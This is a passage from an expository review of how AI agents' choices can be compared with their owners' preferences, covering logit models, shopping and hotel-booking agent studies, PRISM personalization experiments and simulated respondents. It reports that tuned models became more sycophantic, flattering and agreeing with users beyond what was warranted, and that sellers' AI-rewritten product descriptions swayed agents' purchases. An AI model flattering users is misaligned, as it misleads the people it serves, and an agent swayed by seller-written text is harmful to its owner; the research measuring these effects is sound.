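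Randomization matters because these features are correlated in a real shop. Products at the top of the page tend to sell well, and expensive ones may be better made. An analyst who sees only purchases can't tell whether an agent chose a product for its position or its quality. When the experiment assigns positions at random, position is unrelated to quality, so the analyst can measure its effect on the agent's purchases. The model also includes a separate term for each product, which accounts for the brand and everything else that stays the same from page to page.

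Price enters this model as a logarithm, so a percentage increase in price has the same effect on a cheap product as on an expensive one. If a feature has the weight b and the logarithm of price has the weight −c, then a seller who gains the feature can raise the price by a factor of exp(b/c) without becoming less attractive to the agent. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top has a weight of 1.224 and price has a weight of −1.623. The factor is exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.13, which is a price increase of 113%. The table gives the same calculation for other features and models:

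| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

A higher rating may indicate better quality, but a place in the top row gives little reason to accept double the price. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. Telling the agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce these effects, which also persisted when the agents read a plain list of product data instead of a web page. Telling them to put price first did make them more sensitive to price.

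Sellers can exploit such tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to a given agent, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised market share by 24 points.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on a simpler task. An agent looked at two similar products in separate browser tabs and put the one it judged better in the cart. Sometimes the researchers added a line of text to one page, such as "This product is a best seller!" They also gave the same pairs to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. The table shows, for a selection of models, how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

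| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 Nano | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 62 | 47 | 49 | 3 | 5 |
| Lower price | 25 | 33 | 34 | −1 | 9 |
| Lower price, equal ratings | 76 | 20 | 75 | 1 | not tested |
| Added text | 13 | 37 | 31 | 1 | 10 |
| Seen first | 17 | −9 | −2 | 89 | 4 |

GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model, mostly took whichever product it saw first. The larger models responded to ratings and prices far more strongly than people did, and Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased choosers. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the figure for people averages over 30 individuals with different tastes. If one cares about the brand and another about the colour, ratings will determine few of the group's choices even if every member pays some attention to them. An agent that applies the same weights every time will show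 larger effects than a mixed group, but it isn't necessarily more biased than each person in it. The smaller effects among people may also reflect careless answers. It is more useful for an owner to compare the agent's weights with their own.

Cherep and colleagues also suggest that agents apply rules in order, looking at ratings first and at prices only to break a tie. The rise in GPT-5's price effect from 25 to 76 points when ratings were equal fits this idea, but it would also fit an ordinary logit model, in which any attribute has more influence when the options are otherwise close. Better evidence comes from a test in which even doubling a price had only a modest effect. This suggests that the agents noticed which product was cheaper but gave little weight to how much cheaper.

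The agents behaved similarly when the researchers described the user to them. They largely ignored every feature except price when told that the user was on a tight budget, and nearly always bought the recommended product when told that the user valued experts' recommendations. A user who would pay $50 but not $60 to avoid an hour of layover would have trouble conveying this to such an agent in a general description.

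### Willingness to pay and attitudes to risk

Travel agents face trade-offs between several features at once. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, gave language models 240 choices between two hotel rooms, fitted a logit model and converted its weights into willingness to pay. The attributes came from a 2015 study of guests at a hotel in Hong Kong, which provides a comparison. Without any information about the user, the models valued three of the features as follows, in Hong Kong dollars per night:

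| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |

The guests' figures are not the right answers for any particular user, but the models' figures also changed for reasons that should not matter to anybody. Swapping the order of the two rooms lowered Llama's value for the view from 511 to 193 and raised GPT-4o's from 116 to 365. Leaving breakfast and evening cocktails out of the club's description roughly halved what the models would pay for the club. Adding a sentence or two about boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view roughly doubled the view's value for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. A hotel could make a room more attractive to these agents just by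 writing a longer description.

Information about the user often had extreme effects. When the prompt included three earlier choices, all for the more expensive room, the models' willingness to pay for the club rose to between 6 and 10 times its previous level. Three choices can't justify such a large change. The models overreacted much as maximum likelihood does, whereas hierarchical Bayes would have kept the estimate much closer to the average guest's. Ellis and Huang's agents did well with only two choices, but those involved simple lotteries, and the score measured only how often the agent was right, not how far its estimate of the person had moved.

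When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers could not estimate its willingness to pay for anything. When they described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, its estimated willingness to pay for the club was HK$92,562 a night, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The estimate is so high because it is calculated by dividing by the price weight, which should be close to zero for someone who isn't paying. But when the researchers also added three expensive past choices, the price weight changed sign, as if the user preferred to pay more.

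Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured attitudes to risk in twelve models. They could observe more than the models' choices, because a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the logit formula. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, replaces the noise level s in that formula.

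If a model must answer with only "A" or "B", its scores for these two tokens serve as utilities. Researchers can read these scores directly in models with public weights. They also set the temperature, so they can measure how strong a preference is separately from how consistent the answers are, which they can't do with people. For the closed models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the utilities from repeated choices.

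The options were investment portfolios with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. Buchanan and Foster modelled a portfolio's utility as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model was risk averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. An agent prefers the safer one if β is above about 0.0045, so Ministral 3 would choose it while Qwen 3 would choose the riskier one. An investor who left the decision to an agent would get a different portfolio depending on which company's model it used.

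The models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and they seldom preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but they broke the logit model's independence assumption. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and risk, which should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.50, and the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. The logit formula guarantees independence only if each option's score stays fixed, and adding an option changes the prompt, which can change every score. These shifts mostly changed the strength of a preference rather than its direction, so they would change the agent's choice mainly when two options were close.

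Most of the models also strongly favoured one label when offered two identical portfolios. Buchanan and Foster showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes the effect of position from the estimates of β. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. With targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the new estimates on unseen portfolios were 0.00009 and 0.0046. A developer may therefore be able to give an agent an owner's preference weights directly, at least in a task this simple. All these models answered without reasoning first, so their attitudes to risk might differ if they reasoned before choosing.

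Newer models do better in some respects. The latest ones that Allouah and colleagues tested almost never broke a simple instruction about budget, colour or brand. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent model in the hotel study, came closest to the guests' values for most features and changed least when the researchers reworded the prompts, but it reacted most extremely to descriptions of the user. Estimates for one version of an agent may be wrong for the next, because an update can change or even reverse a tendency. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row of the mock shop, and the official release favoured the top row.

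### Comparing an owner's weights with an agent's

Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or independent evaluators publish profiles of how shopping agents respond to position, price and labels. An owner could go further and check whether an agent makes the trade-offs they would make themselves. For flights, the audit could work as follows:

1. Estimate the owner's weights from their own choices.
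2. Give the agent the instructions and booking history that it would have in normal use.
3. Show it several hundred made-up lists of flights, with prices, layovers, departure times and positions set at random, and record its choices without booking anything.
4. Fit the same logit model to the agent's choices, with an extra term for position.
5. Convert both sets of weights into dollars.

The agent doesn't get tired, and each list can go to a fresh copy that remembers none of the others, so its weights can be estimated much more precisely than the owner's. Suppose the audit gives these results for the owner from the first example:

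| Feature | Owner's weight | Value to owner | Agent's weight | Value to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 of price | −1.0 | | −2.0 | |
| One hour of layover | −0.5 | −$50 | −0.4 | −$20 |
| Departure before 7 a.m. | −0.8 | −$80 | −0.4 | −$20 |
| First in the list | 0 | $0 | +0.6 | +$30 |

The agent will pay only $20 to avoid an hour of layover, while its owner would pay $50. Their raw weights for layovers are similar (0.4 for the agent and 0.5 for the owner), but the agent gives price twice as much weight.

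Flight A from that example ($300, one-hour layover) is worth $130 more to the owner than flight B ($200, four-hour layover, early departure). Ignoring list position, the agent's utilities are −6.4 for A and −6.0 for B, so it prefers the wrong flight. It books B 73% of the time when B is listed first and 45% of the time when A is. The owner therefore loses about $95 or $59 on average, respectively, even though the owner doesn't care about the order. Calculating this loss over many realistic lists is more useful than comparing weights one by one, because a wrong weight does no harm when one flight is better in every way.

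The weakest part of the audit is the estimate of the owner's preferences. In the earlier shrinkage example, the typical error in the layover weight after twenty choices was still about 0.33, or $33 an hour, so a $30 gap between owner and agent could be due entirely to error in that estimate. The auditor doesn't need the estimate to judge effects of position or description length. No owner wants a flight because of its place in the list or the length of its description, so any such effect counts against the agent.

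An agent can also pass the audit if it learned from the same flawed data that the auditor uses. If the owner exaggerated in a hypothetical survey what they would pay for a short layover, an agent trained on that survey will have weights that match the auditor's, and the owner will still overpay. The auditor should therefore keep some of the owner's real bookings away from the agent and check its predictions against those. The audit also won't show that an agent ignores refundability if the made-up flights don't vary in it.

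Some agents have no stable weights. If an agent always takes the cheapest flight once it has read the word "budget", the logit model will fit badly or give meaningless dollar values, and the auditor should report the rule instead. Because independence fails, weights estimated from lists of two flights may not hold for lists of fifty, so the test lists should be as long as real ones. They should also use airlines' real descriptions, since sellers can write them to appeal to agents. The audit tests only how an agent chooses from a list it is given. In normal use the agent searches for flights itself, and it may never check a second airport nearby even if its choices among the flights it finds match the owner's weights perfectly.

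## Stated preferences and ratings of AI responses

An owner also has preferences about how an assistant answers, such as how long its replies are or how readily it disagrees. In 2026, commercial assistants learn these preferences mainly through text. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that tell it what it should know about them and how they want it to respond (OpenAI, *Personalizing ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT's memory can also draw on past chats, saved details, files and connected apps such as Gmail (OpenAI, *Memory in ChatGPT*).

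Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists communication preferences among the things Claude remembers. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users can read and edit each note, and that Cowork, the product in which users hand Claude whole tasks, now uses the same notes. Google's Gemini draws on past chats, users' instructions and connected apps. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), deployed systems usually personalize responses by adding text about the user to the prompt.

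In conjoint terms, a custom instruction is a stated preference, but neither instructions nor memories contain part-worths. A note that the owner likes concise answers doesn't record how much detail they would give up for concision. ChatGPT also has a few settings that look more like attributes with levels, and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji use.

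### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence on how well such statements match people's reactions comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first rated from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI model be factual, creative, safe and so on. They also wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. Each participant then held up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated every response from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100, and continued with the model they had rated highest. Afterwards, they rated the chosen response on the qualities from the initial survey and said how much each had mattered to their choice.

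This resembles an old-fashioned conjoint study based on ratings, except that the attributes of the responses varied because 21 different models wrote them, not because someone designed the options.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) calls the survey answers stated preferences and the ratings revealed preferences. The ratings barely qualify as revealed preferences, because their main consequence was that the participant continued the conversation with the top-rated model.

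### Stated priorities and measured features

Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 rated responses from 1,396 of the participants, who had a median of six conversations each. They measured twelve features of each response's text. Seven were meant as proxies for qualities in the survey, such as the number of caveats for safety. The other five, such as length, measured things the survey hadn't asked about. They estimated each feature's average weight by comparing responses to the same message. The table shows how much a rating changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation.

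| Feature of the response | Meant to stand for | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | not in the survey | +5.6 |
| Similarity to the user's message | helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | not in the survey | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | not in the survey | +1.9 |
| Freedom from obvious defects | good writing | +1.6 |
| Caveats and warnings | safety | 0.0 |

The responses had a median length of 57 words, so the weight on length may not apply to an assistant whose responses are already a page long.

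Survey participants rated nearly every quality as important, as people tend to do when they rate attributes one at a time. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each person's rating of a quality with that person's own average. They then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority by this measure also gave more weight to the text feature that represented it. On average, people whose priority was one standard deviation higher gave the feature only 0.09 rating points more weight, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

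The result changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other people's perceptions. For each of the 21 models, they calculated how factual, creative or safe other participants had found its responses. People who gave a quality higher priority did prefer models that others saw as strong on it, and the corresponding figure was 0.93 points. It fell to about zero when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality. The survey answers therefore did contain information, which the text features had partly hidden. The number of caveats in a response, for example, barely predicted whether a participant found it safe. The averages over many raters were also less noisy than the measurements of single responses, which may explain some of the difference.

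Participants tended to perceive longer responses as more factual. An assistant that learned from these participants' ratings could therefore satisfy an owner who tells it to "be factual" just by giving longer responses.

Concrete requests were easier to interpret. Participants could comment freely after each conversation, and a set of rules picked out comments asking for shorter or longer answers. The rules identified requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, but missed most indirect requests. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone who asked for shorter answers after every other conversation would give length a weight of about zero instead of 5.6. The link was weaker but still clear when they used only requests made before the rating. People's relative priorities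 in the survey added no detectable information about this weight.

Oddly, a request for a shorter answer did not predict how a person had weighted length in the conversation they were commenting on. Perhaps people complain about length just after choosing a long response they liked for other reasons.

These results support asking owners about things they can see on the screen, as ChatGPT's settings for formatting and emoji do. However, the evidence is only for length, and the comparable estimate for formatting was too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

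### How much personal information improves predictions

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses a person had rated higher in a conversation kept out of the estimation. A pooled model, which used the text features and the identity of the model that wrote each response, was right for 65.8% of pairs. They added different kinds of personal information to it:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
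|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Add the person's own feature weights | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, linked to others' perceptions | +0.02 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

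A gain of 0.13 percentage points is one extra correct prediction in about 770. Only the gain from comments was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it was one of twelve comparisons.

The third row is the closest to hierarchical Bayes, because Chen and colleagues shrank each person's weights towards the pooled ones. These weights improved predictions of how high a person's ratings would be, but not of which response the person would prefer, which is what an assistant needs to know.

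People differed in how much weight they gave to length, with an average weight of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar responses. But six conversations per person were too few to identify them. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated. Their simulations showed that this would happen even if the differences between people were real and as large as estimated.

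An average gain close to zero can also hide larger gains for a few owners. Someone in the 9% would benefit a good deal from an assistant that took that into account, while most people would notice no difference. The results average accuracy over all participants, so they don't show whether this happened.

### The same people two years later

Better predictions of old ratings are only useful if they lead to responses people like more. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested this by inviting PRISM's participants back. The 530 who returned talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

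- **Base** was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.
- **Pooled tuning** was the same model after training on all of PRISM's ratings together.
- **Personalized tuning** also learned a separate set of numbers for each participant from their own ratings in 2023, and used them whenever that person wrote.
- **Prompting** gave an untuned model a description of the participant. Some participants got a version based only on demographics, and others got one that included a summary of their past preferences written by GPT-4o.

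Each participant held four conversations with every model. They picked a favourite after the first response, then rated each model after the full conversation and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

| Model | Picked after first response | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
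| Base | 22.0% | | |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Pooled tuning produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings without using any information about the individual. The remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant, but the corresponding differences in first picks and prices were only borderline significant. The volunteer study of reward factorization had no pooled model for comparison, so a single adjustment for everybody may also explain much of its 67% win rate.

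The prices came from a hypothetical version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, in which nobody had to pay. If people overstated all four prices by the same percentage, their ranking would still be correct. But the figures can't show that anyone would pay ten cents a week more for personalized tuning than for pooled tuning. Kirk and colleagues recommend using real stakes in future work.

Response length accounts for much of the results. First responses averaged 355 characters for the two tuned models, 306 for the base model and 262 for prompting. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. If length alone mattered, the tuned models' odds would be about 1.25 times the base model's, and prompting's about 0.82 times. The actual ratios were 1.46 for personalized tuning, 1.31 for pooled tuning and 0.80 for prompting. Length could therefore explain nearly all of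 the drop in odds from prompting and most of the gain from pooled tuning, but only about half of the gain from personalized tuning.

This makes the prompting result a poor guide to ChatGPT or Claude, which use the same general approach with much stronger models. Kirk and colleagues also note this limitation, citing their small models and untuned prompts. An instruction to match the length of the base model's responses might have removed most of the penalty.

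Tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them more than was warranted. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations from 1 to 10, and the tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the untuned ones on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on presenting themselves as a friend, and 0.46 higher on giving specific, tailored content. Controlling for length, each point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, and each point of specificity with a rating 4.9 points higher. The rise in sycophancy therefore corresponded to about 1.1 rating points, and the rise in specificity to about 2.2.

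An owner who rates a flattering answer highly has shown that they enjoyed reading it, but not that they want an assistant that flatters them for years. Pooled and personalized tuning both learn from this kind of rating, so predicting an individual's ratings more accurately would not solve the problem. The experiment didn't measure longer-term effects.

Participants also rated how acceptable they found different ways of personalizing an AI. Methods that ask users directly, by having them state preferences or rate responses, averaged 74 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 53. Participants found the use of chat history useful but were less comfortable with it. These ratings suggest that an assistant can ask its owner some questions, though people who accept questions in a survey may be less willing to answer them every week.

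### Learned summaries of the user

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. In its method, PLUS, a small language model writes a short summary of what a user likes, based on a few of their past choices. A reward model then uses the summary to predict which of two new responses the user will choose. The two models are trained in turns, the reward model to predict choices from the summaries and the summarizer to write summaries that make those predictions more accurate.

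An untrained summarizer often misidentified the user's preference. When a user's choices showed only a preference for cats, it might write that the user liked short, factual information. After training, it wrote that the user was interested in cats.

| Users | Pooled model | PLUS |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed: prefer either cats or dogs | 44% | 100% |
| Constructed: value either helpfulness or honesty | 58% | 69% |
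| Constructed: value some of four qualities | 54% | 62% |
| PRISM participants in the training data | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| PRISM participants not in the training data | 62.9% | 59.7% |

The summaries made predictions worse for new PRISM users. Even for known users, the 3.1-point gain is uncertain because the test set had only about 1,000 pairs. Nam and colleagues may also have measured that gain against a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues' pooled model had reached 65.8% on PRISM with a dozen text features and the names of the models, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the test pairs were different.

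When Nam and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict new users' choices, giving it a PLUS summary of each user raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without the summary, so switching to GPT-4.1 improved accuracy more than giving GPT-4o the summary did. For participants in the training data, summaries still raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about three percentage points.

Nam and colleagues also report that when GPT-4o had the summaries, its responses to new users won 72% of comparisons against its default responses. A reward model, rather than people, judged these comparisons. It received each user's answers to the PRISM survey and predicted only about 62% of real choices. The published summaries often list similar preferences, such as detailed and balanced answers, so some of the 72% may come from changes that would suit almost anybody.

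### Why the gains differ so much

PRISM's participants gave few answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. With up to four responses per conversation, a typical participant's first ratings imply about 30 pairs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found that their best method for new users came close to the accuracy of models trained on a user's full data with between 30 and 300 pairs. Those users were simulated and never contradicted themselves. Real people's ratings are noisier, so 30 of their pairs contain less information. (PRISM's pairs also overlap, since each response appears in several of them.)

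More answers from each person might help. Chen and colleagues found no clear improvement as the number of earlier conversations grew, but they could only test up to six. They also describe *LiteraryTaste* (Chung and colleagues, 2025), in which 60 readers each compared 100 pairs of creative texts. The readers' stated tastes were still of limited use for modelling their choices. This suggests that collecting more comparisons doesn't make a general statement of taste a good predictor of choices. It doesn't show how well the first 50 choices would have predicted the rest, which matters more for an assistant.

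Weak disagreement has better support as an explanation. If everybody prefers the same response, there is nothing to personalize. Dong and colleagues compared several methods on three datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority | Share of each user's choices that match the majority's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated, with opposing tastes | 98% | 51–59% |
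| Personal-LLM | Simulated from 8 reward models | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 27% | 81–87% |

Personalization helped most on P-SOUPS and least on the Reddit summaries, where nearly all the methods did about equally well. The Reddit comparison used the five people who had judged the most summaries, so they had given far more answers than PRISM's participants. A perfect model of the majority would have predicted their choices correctly more than 80% of the time, and some of the choices it missed were probably inconsistent.

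But both datasets with large gains used simulated users, and the one with small gains used real people, so it is hard to tell whether disagreement among users or simulation explains the larger gains. Comparing the two simulated datasets helps a little, since the one with more conflict among users also had the larger gain. The Reddit judges also had a fairly narrow task, and people may disagree more about the tone of an assistant they use every day than about which summary is better.

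Creative writing might be more promising. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted a separate model to each reader's judgments of stories and found two clusters. General readers mostly fell into one, and literary critics and experts into the other. However, the readers came from several existing datasets with different texts, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the texts.

Poor features probably explain part of Chen and colleagues' result, since most of their text features hardly matched what people perceived. Personalized tuning in PRISM-X could learn its own features, yet it beat pooled tuning only slightly. An earlier method with learned features had gained 1.4 points on PRISM. Better features alone don't seem to produce large gains from this little data.

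Much of the contrast with PLUS arises because its large gains came from simulated users built to follow a simple rule, which a few choices are enough to identify. An experiment that collected several hundred choices from each of a few hundred real people, on questions where they are known to disagree, would separate these explanations much better than any of these studies can.

Fitting reward models to individual users also lowered the models' scores on standard tests of safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues found drops of up to 20% on the datasets where users disagreed strongly, but little change on the Reddit summaries, where there was less to personalize.

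### Simulated respondents

A new owner hasn't answered any questions yet, but a language model could answer for them. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, did this for conjoint analysis. They collected up to 1,000 posts from each of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. For every question, a program searched the person's posts for relevant passages and gave them to GPT-5.1, which answered as that person. The researchers call the result a "customer digital twin".

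Xuan and colleagues tested the twins on 163 posts in which someone had compared two options and named a favourite, such as a 1440p screen over a 4K one. The twin had to predict the favourite using only earlier posts. They report an accuracy of 87.7%, though their counts of 149 right answers and 14 wrong ones give 91%.

Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but guessing is too easy a standard. More informative baselines would be the accuracy of always naming the option most forum members prefer and GPT-5.1's accuracy without any posts. Someone who writes that 4K is overrated has probably written it before, so GPT-5.1 may get some answers right by finding an earlier statement of the same opinion. That would still be useful to an assistant, but it is different from working out a trade-off the person has never discussed.

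The 200 twins then chose one monitor from each of 16 pairs of made-up monitors, and Xuan and colleagues fitted a logit model to the choices. Panel type affected the choices most, and the twins preferred 4K to 8K. The monitors had no prices, so the weights can't be converted into willingness to pay, and the preference for 4K may reflect an assumption that 8K costs more. The constant in the fitted model is larger than a balanced set of pairs should produce, which suggests that the twins tended to pick the same side of the pair regardless of which monitor was there. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared the twins' choices directly with those of the real users.

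Kirk and colleagues made that comparison. They had GPT-4o play each returning participant, based on the person's demographics and what they had written in 2023 about their values and wishes. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

| | Named the person's favourite model |
|---|---|
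| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o after reading the real conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings from the same session | 69% |

The simulated rankings closely matched the four models' overall popularity (correlation of 0.98 or more) but captured little about individual preferences. About a third of participants ranked personalized tuning first, so predicting that choice for everyone would have done as well as GPT-4o did after its own conversations.

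The simulated users also had preferences that real participants did not share. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position 7% of the time, although the order was random. Real participants only slightly preferred the last position. The simulated users also raised different topics from real people, differed much less from one another, and flattered the models far more. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have developed better simulators since GPT-4o's release in 2024, so these figures do not show the limit of what simulation can do.

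### A starting estimate for a new owner

Simulated respondents could perhaps supply the population distribution that hierarchical Bayes starts from. They got the overall order of the four models right, so they could give a rough idea of the average part-worths. But this might not hold for trade-offs with money, where simulated respondents could make errors like those the language models made in the hotel study.

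The variation among simulated travellers is a bigger concern. Suppose their average aversion to an hour of layover is the correct 0.5, but they are so alike that the variance is 0.05 instead of 0.25. For the owner in the shrinkage example, whose choices suggest an aversion of 1.5, the estimate after four choices would be 0.55 instead of 0.70, and it would take twenty choices to reach 0.70. The assistant would therefore take longer to adapt to an owner with unusual preferences. A survey of a few hundred real people would be a safer source for the variance, even if developers used simulation to decide what to ask them.

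Unlike a population average, twins built from a person's own writing start with information about that person. Most new owners haven't written 1,000 posts about monitors, though many have years of email. The assistant could treat the twin's answers as a third source of data, alongside survey answers and real bookings, with its own noise level. To estimate that noise level, the developer would have to compare twins' answers with the real choices of the same people.

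## Whether people give the same answer twice

In the 2025 follow-up to PRISM, people's ratings matched the model they named as their favourite only 69% of the time, although they gave the ratings and the favourite in the same session. Market researchers and reward-learning researchers usually treat such contradictions as noise around a stable preference. Psychologists have a rival explanation, which is that people often have no preference until somebody asks, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, asking more questions may not help an assistant estimate its owner's part-worths more accurately, because the questions partly create them.

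*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 work on "the construction of preference". Some of the evidence is older. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that people may prefer one option when choosing directly but give the other a higher number on a scale. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman showed that people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

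An owner could pick flight A over flight B but rate B higher. An assistant that learned from ratings would then book a different flight from one that learned from choices, even though both calculated correctly.

### The effect of a third option

The other options on the screen can also change what people choose. *DeepHalo* (2026), which presents a choice model designed for such *context effects*, lists three of them. In flight terms they are:

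- **Decoy effect.** Adding a flight that is worse than flight A in every way makes A more popular.
- **Compromise effect.** Adding a very fast and very expensive flight makes a mid-priced flight more popular.
- **Similarity effect.** Adding a flight that closely resembles A takes customers mainly from A.

Mixed logit can represent the similarity effect, as it did for the duplicate flight, but not the other two. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a decoy in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a London trip without coffee raises the share who choose London with coffee to 40%.

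In a logit model, a new option can only take customers away from the existing ones, so the share choosing London with coffee could never rise above 30%. This is true even if people's tastes differ, because anyone for whom London with coffee has the highest utility of the three trips also prefers it to Paris, and so was already among the 30%.

A model that ignores the decoy also underestimates how much people prefer Paris to London. If 55% choose Paris, 40% choose London and 5% choose London without coffee, the logit model puts Paris ahead of London by ln(55/40), or 0.32. When only the two original trips were offered, 70% chose Paris, which put it ahead by ln(70/30), or 0.85. An airline could distort an assistant's estimates in the same way by listing a worse fare beside the one it wants to sell.

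De Peuter and colleagues argue that people with stable preferences can still behave like this. In their model, which builds on earlier work in cognitive science, people can only estimate each option's utility roughly. They also compare the options one attribute at a time, sometimes wrongly, then use both kinds of evidence to pick the option with the highest expected utility. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, which suggests that London with coffee is a fairly good option, but Paris doesn't clearly beat any other option. Doing these calculations exactly would take too long, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them.

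One test of the model used people's judgments of which of two voting districts was more compact. The utilities it inferred had a rank correlation of 0.62 with other participants' rankings of whole sets of districts, compared with 0.16 for a Bradley-Terry model. If there were no ties, the model put about 81% of pairs in the same order as those rankings, and the Bradley-Terry model about 58%. The model also predicted 75 people's judgments of rental properties better than the alternatives did, using up to 25 questions per person.

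The advantage may be smaller on ordinary menus, because the property data came from questions designed to produce context effects. On a set of choices between cars, the new model did no better than a simpler extension of the logit model in which the weights shift with the options on offer. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) presents another extension that analysts can use to check whether their data contain such effects.

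An assistant can avoid decoys more easily than it can model them, because it can remove every flight that is worse than another in all respects before showing its owner the list. It can't avoid compromise effects this way, which is another reason to record every option it shows.

### Repeated consumer and health surveys

The simplest test of stability is to ask people the same questions twice. Mørkbak and Olsen, in *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, did this with real purchases. Twenty-five people in Copenhagen made 12 choices between bags of apples, and a random draw decided which choice they had to pay for and take home. They repeated the exercise two weeks later.

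Health researchers have run larger retests with hypothetical choices between states of health. These include *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, by Xie, Wu and Chen (2022), and *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, by Gamper, Holzner and colleagues. Kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement.

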